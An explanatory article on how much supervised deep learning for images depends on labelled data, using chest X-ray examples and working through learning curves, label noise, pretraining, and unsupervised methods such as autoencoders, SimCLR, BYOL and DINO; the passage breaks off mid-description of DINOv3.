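# How far supervised deep learning depends on labelled data, and whether unsupervised learning can reduce the need for labels

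## What does it mean to learn with labels or without them?

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program called a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since the early 2010s it has been the main technique for recognising what a picture shows, and people use it to identify faces, sort photographs and look for disease in medical scans. Most of these systems began with supervised learning, in which people label each example with the correct answer and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. Labelling takes time and money, and in some fields only a few specialists can do it. Unsupervised learning, which uses no human labels, might reduce the need for them, but researchers disagree about how much.

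### How a label changes a network

A hospital might want a program that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A neural network turns those numbers into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Here the output is a number p between 0 and 1, which represents the probability of fluid. The calculations multiply the values passing through the network by adjustable numbers called weights. The calculations are arranged in layers, each working on the results of the layer before, and a "deep" network has many layers. In a new network the weights are random, so p does not yet reflect whether the X-ray shows fluid.

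A radiologist now marks the X-ray "fluid" (y = 1) or "no fluid" (y = 0). The loss measures how badly the network's output, p, fits this label. A common choice is −ln p when the label is "fluid" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "no fluid". If p = 0.2, the loss is 1.61 for "fluid" and 0.22 for "no fluid".

Training works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. For a weight w in the last layer that multiplies some value x, the rule is

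new w = old w − η(p − y)x

where η (eta) is the step size. With x = 0.5, η = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the label "fluid" raises the weight by 0.04 and the label "no fluid" lowers it by 0.01. The image and the network are the same in both cases; only the label differs, and it decides which way the weight moves. Earlier layers need a longer version of the same calculation. The program repeats all this over thousands of X-rays, usually many times, until the loss stops falling.

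### ImageNet and the 2012 result

ImageNet made this the normal way to train vision systems. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 photographs under 21,841 concepts from a dictionary-like database of English, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that a model "trained on ImageNet" has usually learned from the 2012 contest data alone, which means about 1.28 million training images. Nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and the best error rate in those years was 25.8%. (An error means that the right category was missing from the program's five best guesses.) In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network and won with 16.4%, about ten percentage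 points ahead of the runner-up; by 2014 nearly all entries were deep networks, as *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) recounts. The 2012 network has 60 million weights, according to the 2017 journal reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, far more than anyone could expect to set well from a few thousand pictures. Fast graphics processors also made the result possible, but the approach that others copied was to train a deep network on a very large labelled collection.

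### Training with fewer labels, or with none

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays. For supervised learning, a radiologist has to label every X-ray used for training. Other learning settings differ in what they require besides the images.

Unsupervised learning requires only the images. A classic version sorts them into groups by similarity. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* (Zabihollahy, Mankaruos and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that such groups will match something biological, such as malignant and benign tissue. But ten thousand X-rays could just as well fall into groups by body size or by the make of the machine, and somebody still has to look at the groups and name them.

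Self-supervised learning also starts from the images alone, but it creates a training target from them. The program might turn each X-ray by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to output the angle. The program sets the angle itself, so the loss and the weight updates work as before, with no radiologist involved. The purpose is for the network to learn about the structure of a chest while learning to predict the angle. Zabihollahy and colleagues class this as a type of unsupervised learning, which fits the wider sense of "unsupervised" as any training without human labels. Raghu and Schmidt (2020), in *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, note that one can also class it as supervised, since the network trains on labels of a sort.

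In semi-supervised learning, the radiologist labels a small part of the archive, say 200 X-rays, and the model trains on those and the 9,800 unlabelled ones.

Weak supervision covers labels that are easy to get but flawed. The hospital's X-rays already have written reports, and a program can search these for words that mean fluid and turn each hit into a label. Some labels will be wrong, such as when a report mentions fluid that has since cleared. Zhou, in *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, calls this inaccurate supervision. In what he calls inexact supervision, the label is right but coarse, such as "fluid" for a whole image with no mark to show where the fluid is. Zhou also includes incomplete supervision, in which only some examples have labels, and this makes semi-supervised learning one form of weak supervision. *Vision techniques for anatomical structures in laparoscopic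 surgery*, a review of image analysis for keyhole operations, instead treats semi-supervised and weakly supervised learning as separate settings. Its example of a weak label is a set of stripes that replaces a full annotation of the scene. This narrower usage is more convenient for counting labels, because producing 200 careful labels and producing 10,000 careless ones place very different demands on a hospital.

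### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it has to learn everything from the labelled X-rays, including how to pick out an edge or a rib. The usual alternative has two steps. In pretraining, the network first learns a broad task from other data, very often sorting ImageNet photographs into their 1,000 categories. In fine-tuning, the hospital replaces the output layer with one that outputs "fluid" or "no fluid" and continues training the network on its own labelled X-rays. Raghu and Schmidt wrote in 2020 that downloading a pretrained network and fine-tuning it had become the standard procedure for most new applications. They list better accuracy, faster training and less need for labelled data among its benefits.

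A network that has learned from photographs needs fewer labelled X-rays because its early layers already respond to edges, textures and simple shapes, which X-rays also contain. Later layers combine these into an embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents an image. If X-rays with fluid already tend to have different embeddings from X-rays without it, a few labelled examples may be enough to learn to separate the two groups. In the simplest version, the hospital keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a new last layer. With an embedding of 1,000 numbers, it then has to learn about 1,000 weights from its labels, compared with 60 million if it trained a network like the 2012 winner from scratch.

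How much this saves depends on how much the two tasks have in common. Zabihollahy and colleagues warn that ImageNet pretraining may add little for pathology slides, because magnified tissue looks so different from everyday photographs. Several groups have therefore pretrained foundation models, which are large networks meant to be adapted to many tasks, on large numbers of pathology slides.

Pretraining may use labels too. A hospital that fine-tunes a network pretrained on ImageNet needs fewer labels from its radiologists, but it also benefits from more than a million labels that other people gave to photographs. Self-supervised pretraining uses no such labels. To judge a claim that a method "needs only 200 labels", readers therefore need to know whether its pretraining used labels.

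### Who can supply the label

Any adult can do some kinds of labelling. The ImageNet team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, showed them candidate pictures with a definition of the category, and asked whether each picture contained the object. Several people voted on each image. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the number of votes needed varied with the category. A good consensus on "Burmese cat" might take five people, while "cat" would take far fewer. The team checked the labels on 1,500 of the ImageNet contest's test images by hand and found five errors.

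Voting of this kind does not help with fluid on an X-ray, since most adults don't know what to look for. This task needs expert labels, which only a trained specialist can give. Datasets can still contain thousands of these labels, and Zabihollahy and colleagues cite a system that learned to grade prostate cancer from 11,000 biopsy images. But the supply of specialists is limited, and labelling takes time they could spend with patients.

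Even experts cannot answer some questions with certainty. A faint shadow at the base of a lung may be a little fluid or an old scar, and two good radiologists may disagree about it. A further scan might settle the question, but many patients never have one. Zabihollahy and colleagues distinguish two terms that people often confuse. The gold standard is the most accurate information available, which in cancer can require long follow-up and molecular tests. Ground truth is data that developers assume to be correct, often based on the opinion of experienced clinicians, and commonly use in place of the gold standard. To make it more reliable, several pathologists may label the same slides and let the majority decide. This multiplies the number of expert labels needed, and the majority can still be wrong. If three radiologists share the same mistaken habit, the network will learn it too. Forensic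 examiners have a similar difficulty with real casework, where there is often no independent way to confirm who left a fingerprint.

### Training, validation and test sets

A network with millions of weights can nearly memorise its training examples and then do badly on new ones, a problem called overfitting. To detect it, developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, and the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training or which of several networks to keep. They hold back the test set to measure the final network's performance. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the training set had 1,281,167 images, the validation set 50,000 and the test set 100,000. The organisers kept the test labels secret so that no team could tune its program to them.

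The test set needs labels even when training does not. Somebody may train a network on 10,000 X-rays without any human labels, but they can only find out whether it detects fluid by comparing its outputs with answers that people trust. The number of these answers limits how precisely anyone can measure the network's accuracy. If a network is right on 90% of n test images, the standard error of that figure is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). With 100 test images, this is 3 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily lie between about 84% and 96%. With 10,000, it is 0.3 points. A hospital that wants to compare two good systems may therefore need many expert labels for the comparison alone. Labels in the validation set count too, although reports of "label-free" training can easily omit them.

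### Two measures of accuracy: AUC and mean IoU

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one answer is rare. If 5 X-rays in 100 show fluid, a program that always outputs "no fluid" is right 95% of the time but never detects fluid. Medical studies therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of positive cases the program flags against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that the program gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

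Suppose three X-rays with fluid get the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without fluid get 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each X-ray that shows fluid with each one that doesn't gives six pairs. The X-ray with fluid has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The program that always outputs "no fluid" gives every X-ray the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUC is 0.5.

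The AUC suits yes-or-no questions. In segmentation, where the network assigns each pixel of an image to a class, a common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both the network and the expert marked divided by the area that at least one of them marked. Suppose that in an image of 1,000 pixels the expert marks 100 as fluid and the network marks 80, with 60 in common. The union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU for fluid is 60/120 = 0.5. For the background, the two agree on 880 pixels out of a union of 940, which gives 0.94. Mean IoU is the average over the classes, here 0.72. Plain accuracy would be 94%, because the large and easy background dominates it. Segmentation labels also take more work than yes-or-no labels, because the expert has to trace the outline of the fluid on every test image.

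## How does accuracy fall as labelled examples become fewer?

A network trained on fewer labelled examples usually makes more mistakes on new ones. To measure the loss, researchers train the same kind of network on subsets of different sizes, say 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled X-rays, and test every version on the same test set. The plot of error against the number of training examples is a learning curve. Face collections with millions of labels lie far along such a curve, while most medical and forensic collections lie near its start. A short formula describes most of its shape:

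error = a × n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of labelled training examples, and c is the floor, the error that would remain however many labels the network had. More labels can remove the rest of the error, a × n^(−b), which is a power law in n. The exponent b sets how fast this part shrinks as n grows, and a sets its overall size.

### The three parts of the curve

The formula does not apply when there are very few labelled examples. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) describes a "small data region" at the start of the curve, where a network does little better than guess. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, this region lasted until the network had about 25 images per category. With almost 25,000 labelled photographs, the error could therefore still be close to 99.9%, the rate for random guessing.

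Next comes the power-law region, where the curve is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic, and b is its steepness. The curve then flattens towards the floor. Images too ambiguous for anyone to classify contribute to this floor, as do wrong labels. Hestness and colleagues reached the last region only with toy problems, not real applications.

A network that is too small also stops improving as labelled data is added, which can be mistaken for a limit set by the data. In the same study, a speech recognition network with 1.7 million weights levelled off at around 170 hours of labelled audio, and one with 6 million weights at around 860 hours. The study's main curves therefore use the best network size for each amount of data.

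Researchers still debate why the middle stretch follows a power law. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025), a paper on video, lists several likely causes, including that a few features of natural data are very common and a great many are rare. A toy model shows how this could produce a power law. Suppose that images come in many kinds, that the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k², and that a network gets a kind right once it has seen an example. After n examples, it has seen roughly the √n most common kinds. The remaining kinds make up a share of all images proportional to 1/√n, so the error follows a power law with b = 0.5. If rare kinds make up more of the images, with frequencies proportional to 1/k^1.1, the same calculation gives b ≈ 0.09.

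### What the exponent means in expert hours

When c = 0, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as many labels. That is 4 times as many if b = 0.5, about 10 times if b = 0.3 and about 1,000 times if b = 0.1.

Suppose a radiologist needs two minutes per label and has already labelled 1,000 X-rays, which took 33 hours. With b = 0.5, halving the error takes 4,000 labels in total, or 133 hours. With b = 0.3, it takes about 10,000 labels and 336 hours. With b = 0.1, it takes just over a million labels and 34,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work.

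If error has a floor that more labels cannot remove, reaching a given accuracy takes even more labels. Suppose the error is 20% at 1,000 labels and the floor is 5%. Reaching 10% then means cutting the error above the floor from 15 points to 5. With b = 0.3, that takes 39 times as many labels, compared with 10 times as many if there were no floor.

### The measurements of 2017

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured b for several tasks. For each task, they cut a large dataset into subsets, each roughly twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best network for each subset. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. The last column of this table applies the formula with c = 0.

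| Task | What counts as error | b | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting ImageNet photographs | Best guess is wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Sorting ImageNet photographs | Right category is not in the best five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation | Wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 | 225 times |

For predicting the next word of a text, b was only about 0.066, although the researchers measured a loss rather than the share of wrong answers. Earlier theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1, so real tasks generally needed far more data than theorists expected. The two ImageNet rows come from the same photographs, so b depends on how strictly one counts errors as well as on the images.

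Better network designs lowered the curves without making them steeper, reducing a in the formula but not changing b. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that improved b, but suggested that changes to the data, such as filtering, might.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues at Google (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, used a much larger collection of 300 million images, with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. The supervision was weak: software had produced the labels from web signals, such as links between pages and user behaviour, and about 20% of them were wrong. The team pretrained networks on these images and then fine-tuned them on smaller, carefully labelled collections.

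The gains were modest for so much data. Accuracy on ImageNet was 77.5% for a network trained from scratch and 79.2% for one pretrained on the 300 million images. In segmentation of everyday scenes, mean IoU was 73.6% after pretraining on ImageNet, 75.3% after pretraining on the larger collection, and 76.5% after pretraining on ImageNet first and then the larger collection. Larger networks gained more than smaller ones. The team also pretrained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images, and found that performance on later tasks grew with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of points.

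This logarithmic conclusion, which Hestness and colleagues called curious, is compatible with their power law. When b is small, n^(−b) is close to 1 − b × ln(n) over a limited range, so a shallow power law looks like a logarithm. Accuracy could not keep rising logarithmically for ever, because it would eventually pass 100%. The studies also differ in that Hestness and colleagues used n for the number of labels for the task itself, while Sun and colleagues varied the number of cheap labels used in pretraining.

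### What newer work has changed

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, model error as the sum of a floor and three power laws, for the number of pretraining images, the size of the network and the number of labels used in fine-tuning. Across four image-classification tasks, the exponent for labels was between 0.33 and 0.59, so halving the part of the error that depends on labels took roughly 3 to 8 times as many labels. Because the terms add up, more labels cannot remove the error that comes from too little pretraining or too small a network.

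Yang and colleagues concluded that extra pretraining images usually helped more than extra labels, but their evidence is limited. The pretraining images came from ImageNet, and one of the four tasks was a subset of ImageNet. On another task, the fitted exponent for pretraining images was 10.1, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 on the other three. An exponent of 10.1 would mean that doubling the pretraining images cuts that part of the error about a thousandfold, so it more likely reflects a poor fit. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that such exponents need not be universal, and that the power-law form may itself result from how researchers fit the curves.

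When datasets are already very large, the benefit of adding more data depends on the test. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 1, 10 and 100 billion web images with their accompanying text, using the same amount of computation for each. The largest network's error on ImageNet, with no fine-tuning, fell from 29.6% to 25.6% to 24.9%, so the last tenfold increase in data reduced it by only 0.7 points. In a second test, the network had to identify where photographs of household items came from after seeing ten examples per place, and its error kept falling, from 64.6% to 59.1% to 53.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to rare cultural concepts, which appear often enough to learn only in very large collections.

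Networks trained without any text show a similar split between tasks. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), a network with 7 billion weights improved little on general questions about pictures after training on 2 billion images, but it kept improving on questions about charts and written text up to 8 billion images. A flat curve on one test is therefore weak evidence that a network can't learn more from additional images.

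### Why networks overfit small sets

Many curves pass through three points on a graph, but far fewer pass through three hundred. *Learning from small samples* (Kocaman, 2024) uses this comparison to explain overfitting. With 200 labelled X-rays and 60 million weights, a vast number of weight settings reproduce all the labels. With some settings the network detects fluid, while with others it detects a marker in the corner that happens to appear on most of the X-rays with fluid. Training lowers the loss either way, and only more varied examples can rule out the wrong settings.

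Neural networks can memorise meaningless labels. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) replaced every label in a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, sorted into ten categories, with a random one. They trained 20 networks on this set, each from different random starting weights. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, but on new photographs their accuracy stayed near chance and they contradicted each other with growing confidence. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed with each other on new photographs.

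Whether a network overfits depends on how the labels relate to the images as well as on the number of weights, since the same design could learn something useful or merely memorise. With few labels, a network can more easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Developers can make this harder by adding altered copies of the images, penalising large weights, stopping training early or starting from pretrained weights, as Kocaman describes.

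### Many images of one patient or place

The n in the formula assumes that each example brings new information. Ten X-rays of the same patient share the same ribs, heart and old scars, so the tenth adds less than an X-ray of somebody new. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would be worth as much. If each patient contributes m images and the correlation between images of the same patient is r, a standard formula is

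effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 10,000 X-rays come from 1,000 patients, ten from each, they are equivalent to about 1,800 independent X-rays when r = 0.5, and to 1,000, one per patient, when r = 1. The formula is exact for simple averages but only a rough guide for networks. With b = 0.3, a drop from 10,000 to 1,800 effective examples makes the removable error about 1.7 times as large. A radiologist with two minutes for labelling will therefore usually help more by labelling an X-ray from a new patient than another from a patient already in the dataset.

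In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network without labels on 51 million satellite images, many of which show the same areas at different times. They pretrained another on a random 1.5% of the images, repeating these more often so that each network processed 200 million images in total. To test the embeddings, they gave each new image the category of the labelled images most similar to it. The network trained on 1.5% of the images scored 92.2%, compared with 89.1% for the network trained on all of them.

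Removing about half of ImageNet, whose photographs vary much more, had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy by 4.65 points at a budget of 100 million images. Repetition in the satellite collection is a plausible reason for the difference, although the experiment did not isolate its effect. The small satellite subset's advantage also shrank to 0.76 points when the researchers trained a simple classifier on the embeddings instead of comparing neighbours.

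### What wrong labels do

The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the mistakes are random. Suppose an assistant labels X-rays "fluid" or "no fluid" and gets a random share η (eta) of them wrong. Correct labels push the model's weights one way and wrong labels push them back, so the average push shrinks to 1 − 2η of its full strength. A push half as strong requires four times as many examples. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) derives the general rule that n such labels are worth about n × (1 − 2η)² correct ones. By this rule, 10,000 labels are worth 3,600 correct ones if 20% are wrong, 400 if 40% are wrong, and none if 50% are wrong.

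Random mistakes therefore act like a smaller n, and more labels can make up for them. When there are many categories, the correct label can still be the most common one even if most labels are wrong, because the wrong ones are spread over many alternatives. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study of text classification, cites an earlier finding that networks can still learn when wrong labels outnumber right ones, though they need more data.

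Collecting more labels does not correct systematic mistakes. If the assistant always mistakes a certain kind of old scar for fluid, every new batch of labels repeats the error and the network learns it, which raises the floor c.

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, added labels generated by BiomedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions, to different numbers of expert labels. BiomedCLIP's labels helped only up to 20 to 50 expert labels for photographs of skin, about 100 for tissue slides and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays. Beyond that, they lowered the AUC by as much as 0.14, 0.10 and 0.08 respectively. Larger networks did not solve the problem. On tissue slides, six designs with 8 to 89 million weights all levelled off at an AUC between 0.84 and 0.87 when they relied mainly on BiomedCLIP's labels.

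Xu and colleagues also replaced BiomedCLIP's labelling mistakes with the same proportion of random ones. This raised the AUC by 0.09 to 0.11 on tissue slides and by 0.08 to 0.20 on skin photographs. On chest X-rays, however, BiomedCLIP's own mistakes did slightly less harm than random ones. Its labels there amounted to a rough judgement of normal or abnormal, which still carried some information about many diseases.

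These results suggest a simple rule, which Xu and colleagues tested. A developer trains a network on the expert labels alone, and adds labels from a labelling program only if the network has a lower AUC than that program on the validation set. The rule was right in 39 of 42 cases and needed only 10 to 50 validation labels.

Wrong labels in the test set also distort the curve. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect network has a measured error of 5%.

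### What rare classes do

A large labelled dataset can still contain few examples of a rare disease. If one X-ray in 1,000 shows the disease, 10,000 randomly chosen X-rays will contain about ten examples. Collecting 25 examples would mean labelling about 25,000 X-rays, which would take more than 800 hours at two minutes each. The network may be near its best accuracy on common findings but do little better than guessing on the rare disease.

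Very large collections also have few examples of some categories. The 300 million images that Sun and colleagues used included more than 2 million of flowers but only 131 of train conductors. About 2,000 categories had fewer than 20 images each.

Rare classes have little effect on overall accuracy. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) measured how accuracy changed with the number of labelled sky photographs, using a network pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy was 63.5% with 100 labels and 73.5% with the full set of about 10,000. A fifth of the labels brought it within about 1.1 points of the full result. But scores that give every type of sky equal weight, however rare, rose more slowly and sometimes fell when labels were added. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have stopped labelling too early for the rare types.

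### Why one point on the curve is not enough

Suppose a task's error is 2 × n^(−0.3), where n is the number of labels, and two new methods each halve the error at 100 labels. Method A halves the coefficient from 2 to 1, so it halves the error at every n. Method B has the same effect as adding 900 labels.

| Labels | Ordinary training | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.2% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
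| 1,000 | 25.2% | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| 10,000 | 12.6% | 6.3% | 12.3% |
| 100,000 | 6.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |

Results from 100 labels or fewer would not distinguish method A from method B. At 100,000 labels, method B has lost its advantage, but method A still reaches an accuracy that would otherwise require ten times as many labels. Its accuracy gain has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 3, so the gain in points alone can hide how many labels it still saves.

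Some methods help when data are scarce but do worse than ordinary training when data are plentiful. Besides BiomedCLIP's cheap labels, one example is a form of distillation studied by Yang and colleagues, in which a small trained network guides the training of a larger one. It reduced errors when there were few pretraining images, but ordinary training overtook it as their number grew. Its errors also fell slightly more slowly as fine-tuning labels increased. On one task, for example, its exponent was 0.34 instead of 0.38.

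Since labelling is expensive, developers want to predict the rest of a learning curve from its beginning. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) reports that power laws fitted to about 50 chest X-rays predicted the later plateau well. But in *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) collected learning curves for 265 datasets of tables rather than images, and found that about 14% of the curves got worse at some point or failed to flatten steadily. The share was 28% for a simple type of neural network. The curves of different methods also crossed, which made it harder to find the best method by training on small subsets and discarding the weakest methods.

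## How can a network learn from images that nobody has labelled?

In supervised learning, the loss compares the network's output with a label. Without labels, the training program has to make a target from the images themselves. Many such targets have a useless solution, in which the loss is low although the network has learned nothing. For example, a network trained to give two altered copies of the same X-ray the same embedding can do so by giving every X-ray the same embedding, which researchers call collapse. A method for learning from unlabelled images therefore also needs a way to rule out such solutions.

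### Autoencoders and layer-by-layer pretraining

An autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its own input. One part, the encoder, turns an image into an embedding, and another, the decoder, turns the embedding back into an image. If x is the brightness of a pixel in the original and x′ its brightness in the rebuilt image, then

loss = sum over all pixels of (x − x′)²

The useless solution here is to copy every pixel, which is possible if the embedding is as large as the image. Developers usually prevent this by making the embedding small. An X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 numbers, and if the embedding holds only 128, the encoder has to keep whatever helps most in rebuilding the whole picture, such as the outlines of the ribs and heart. Developers can also add noise to the input and train the network to output the clean image. Collapse is not a danger, as Balestriero and LeCun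 (2025) point out in *LeJEPA*, because a decoder cannot rebuild different images from the same embedding.

However, the loss counts every pixel equally, which is a weakness in medicine. A lesion of 10 × 10 pixels covers 0.2% of the X-ray, so leaving it out of the reconstruction increases the loss very little.

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh used unlabelled data to train deep networks, which often failed to train from random weights. The corrections to the weights could shrink to almost nothing before they reached the first layers. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained one layer at a time. The first layer learned to model the pixels, then its weights stayed fixed while a second layer learned to model the first layer's outputs, and so on. They introduced labels only at the top, and a last round of training adjusted all the layers together. The layers were restricted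 Boltzmann machines, which are related to autoencoders, and other researchers soon showed that autoencoders could be trained layer by layer in the same way.

This kind of pretraining mainly gave the weights a good starting point, which matters most when labels are few. With more than a million labels from ImageNet, faster processors, and units that passed corrections on more reliably, deep networks could learn well from random weights. Labels also directly indicate which details matter for the task, while a layer that models pixels has to model the background as closely as the object. The winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest did not use unsupervised pretraining, although they wrote that they expected it to help.

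### Detecting disease by what a network cannot rebuild

Autoencoders remain useful for anomaly detection, which looks for disease without any training examples of it. A hospital trains an autoencoder on brain scans of healthy people only. The autoencoder then rebuilds each new scan, and the rebuilt image is subtracted from the original. Because the network has only learned to rebuild healthy tissue, it tends to replace a tumour with something like healthy tissue, which leaves a large difference there. Suppose the network rebuilds a tumour pixel of brightness 0.90 as 0.50, and a neighbouring healthy pixel of 0.52 also as 0.50. The squared differences are 0.16 and 0.0004, so a threshold between them flags only the tumour pixel.

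The method works only if the autoencoder rebuilds healthy tissue accurately and everything else poorly. If the embedding is too large, the autoencoder may rebuild the tumour as well, so the program flags nothing. If it is too small, the rebuilt scan is blurred and the program flags the fine folds of a healthy brain. The difference between the original and rebuilt scans measures how unfamiliar something is rather than how dangerous it is, so a scar from an old operation may stand out more than an early tumour.

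The method still needs some labels. Someone has to judge whether each training scan is healthy, although this takes far less time than outlining tumours. Choosing the threshold also requires some scans with known disease.

### Contrastive learning

SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) at Google presented in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, does not rebuild pixels. It trains a network to recognise which two altered images came from the same original:

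1. The program takes a batch of images and makes two copies of each, with a random crop, random colour changes and random blur.
2. The network turns each copy into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns this into a shorter list of numbers.
3. The loss is low if the lists from two copies of the same image are similar and those from different images are not.
4. After training, the developer discards the projection head and keeps the rest.

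The measure of similarity, s, is the cosine of the angle between two lists. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For one matching pair,

loss = −ln [ exp(s of the match / t) / sum of exp(s / t) over the match and all non-matches ]

where t, the temperature, is a number that the developer chooses. Suppose t = 0.5 and the program compares a copy of X-ray A with its matching copy and with three other X-rays.

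| Compared with | s | exp(s / 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Other copy of A | 0.8 | 4.95 |
| X-ray B | 0.3 | 1.82 |
| X-ray C | 0.1 | 1.22 |
| X-ray D | −0.2 | 0.67 |

The four values add up to 8.67, so the match's share is 4.95 / 8.67 = 0.57 and the loss is −ln 0.57 = 0.56. If training raises the match's similarity to 0.9 and lowers B's to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.42. The non-matching images also prevent collapse, in which the network gives every X-ray the same embedding. All four similarities would then be 1, the match's share would be only a quarter, and the loss would rise to 1.39.

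A lower temperature, t, gives the hardest comparisons more weight. X-ray B supplies 49% of the non-matching total at t = 0.5 and 88% at t = 0.1. To compare temperatures, Chen and colleagues kept each pretrained network fixed and trained a last layer on ImageNet's labels. Accuracy was 58.0% at t = 1, 64.4% at t = 0.1 and 59.7% at t = 0.05.

SimCLR needs many non-matching images. A batch of 8,192 images gives each matching pair 16,382 of them, and small batches did worse unless training lasted much longer. In a hospital archive, some non-matching images will have the same diagnosis. If two patients both have fluid around the lungs, the loss still pushes the embeddings of their images apart, although a radiologist would want them close together.

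A network can also match two crops of one photograph by colour alone, without recognising any object, because the crops usually have similar colours. SimCLR blocks this shortcut by changing the colours at random. Making these changes eight times stronger raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered an ordinary supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. The supervised network did not have this shortcut, because its labels already required it to tell objects apart.

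### Self-distillation, from BYOL to DINOv3

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind showed in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* that a network can learn without non-matching images. Their method, BYOL, uses two copies of a network, called online and target. The online network receives one altered copy of an image, and the target network receives another. A small additional network, the predictor, tries to predict the target network's output from the online network's output. The loss is

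loss = 2 − 2 × cosine(prediction, target output)

Training changes only the online network and its predictor. The target network follows slowly, through the rule

target weights = m × old target weights + (1 − m) × online weights

With m = 0.996, the target network closes 0.4% of the gap at each step.

Grill and colleagues trained a network to predict the outputs of another network whose weights were random and never changed. The random network's embeddings gave 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, while the trained network's gave 18.8%. This result led to the idea of using the improved network as the next target and repeating the process.

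BYOL's loss would fall to zero if the network collapsed to giving the same output for every image. The predictor and the slow target guard against this. In a shortened training run, the full method reached 72.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% without the slow target, close to the 0.1% that guessing gives with 1,000 categories. Grill and colleagues hypothesise that if the predictor is nearly perfect, the remaining loss comes from variation in the target that the online embedding does not explain, so throwing information away cannot reduce it. They still got 66.5% without the slow target when the predictor learned faster than the rest of the network, which supports the hypothesis but does not prove that BYOL can never collapse.

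DINO, which Mathilde Caron and colleagues at Facebook introduced in 2021, also has a slowly changing copy, here called the teacher. The teacher receives large crops of an image, and the other network, the student, receives both large and small ones. Each network sorts its crop into a long list of groups that have no names, giving each group a probability. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities:

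loss = −sum over groups of (teacher's probability × ln of student's probability)

DINO trains its networks to assign a small crop of a cat's ear to the same groups as the whole cat. The networks could do this without learning anything useful, by putting every image in one group or by giving all groups equal probability. DINO prevents the first by subtracting a running average from the teacher network's scores, and the second by exaggerating the differences that remain between them.

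*DINOv2* (2023) added a second task, in which the student must match the teacher's output for small patches of the image that are hidden from the student. It also used a larger network and a more carefully chosen collection of images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta, 2025) used a still larger network, with 6.7 billion weights, and about 1.7 billion images selected from 17 billion on Instagram.

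At this size, long training improved the embedding of the whole image but damaged those of the patches, which a network needs for segmentation. After about 200,000 steps, patches began to resemble unrelated parts of the picture. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with Gram anchoring. For each image, the program makes a table of the similarities between all pairs of patches, and the added loss is

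Gram loss = sum of squared differences between the student's table and the table of an earlier version of the teacher

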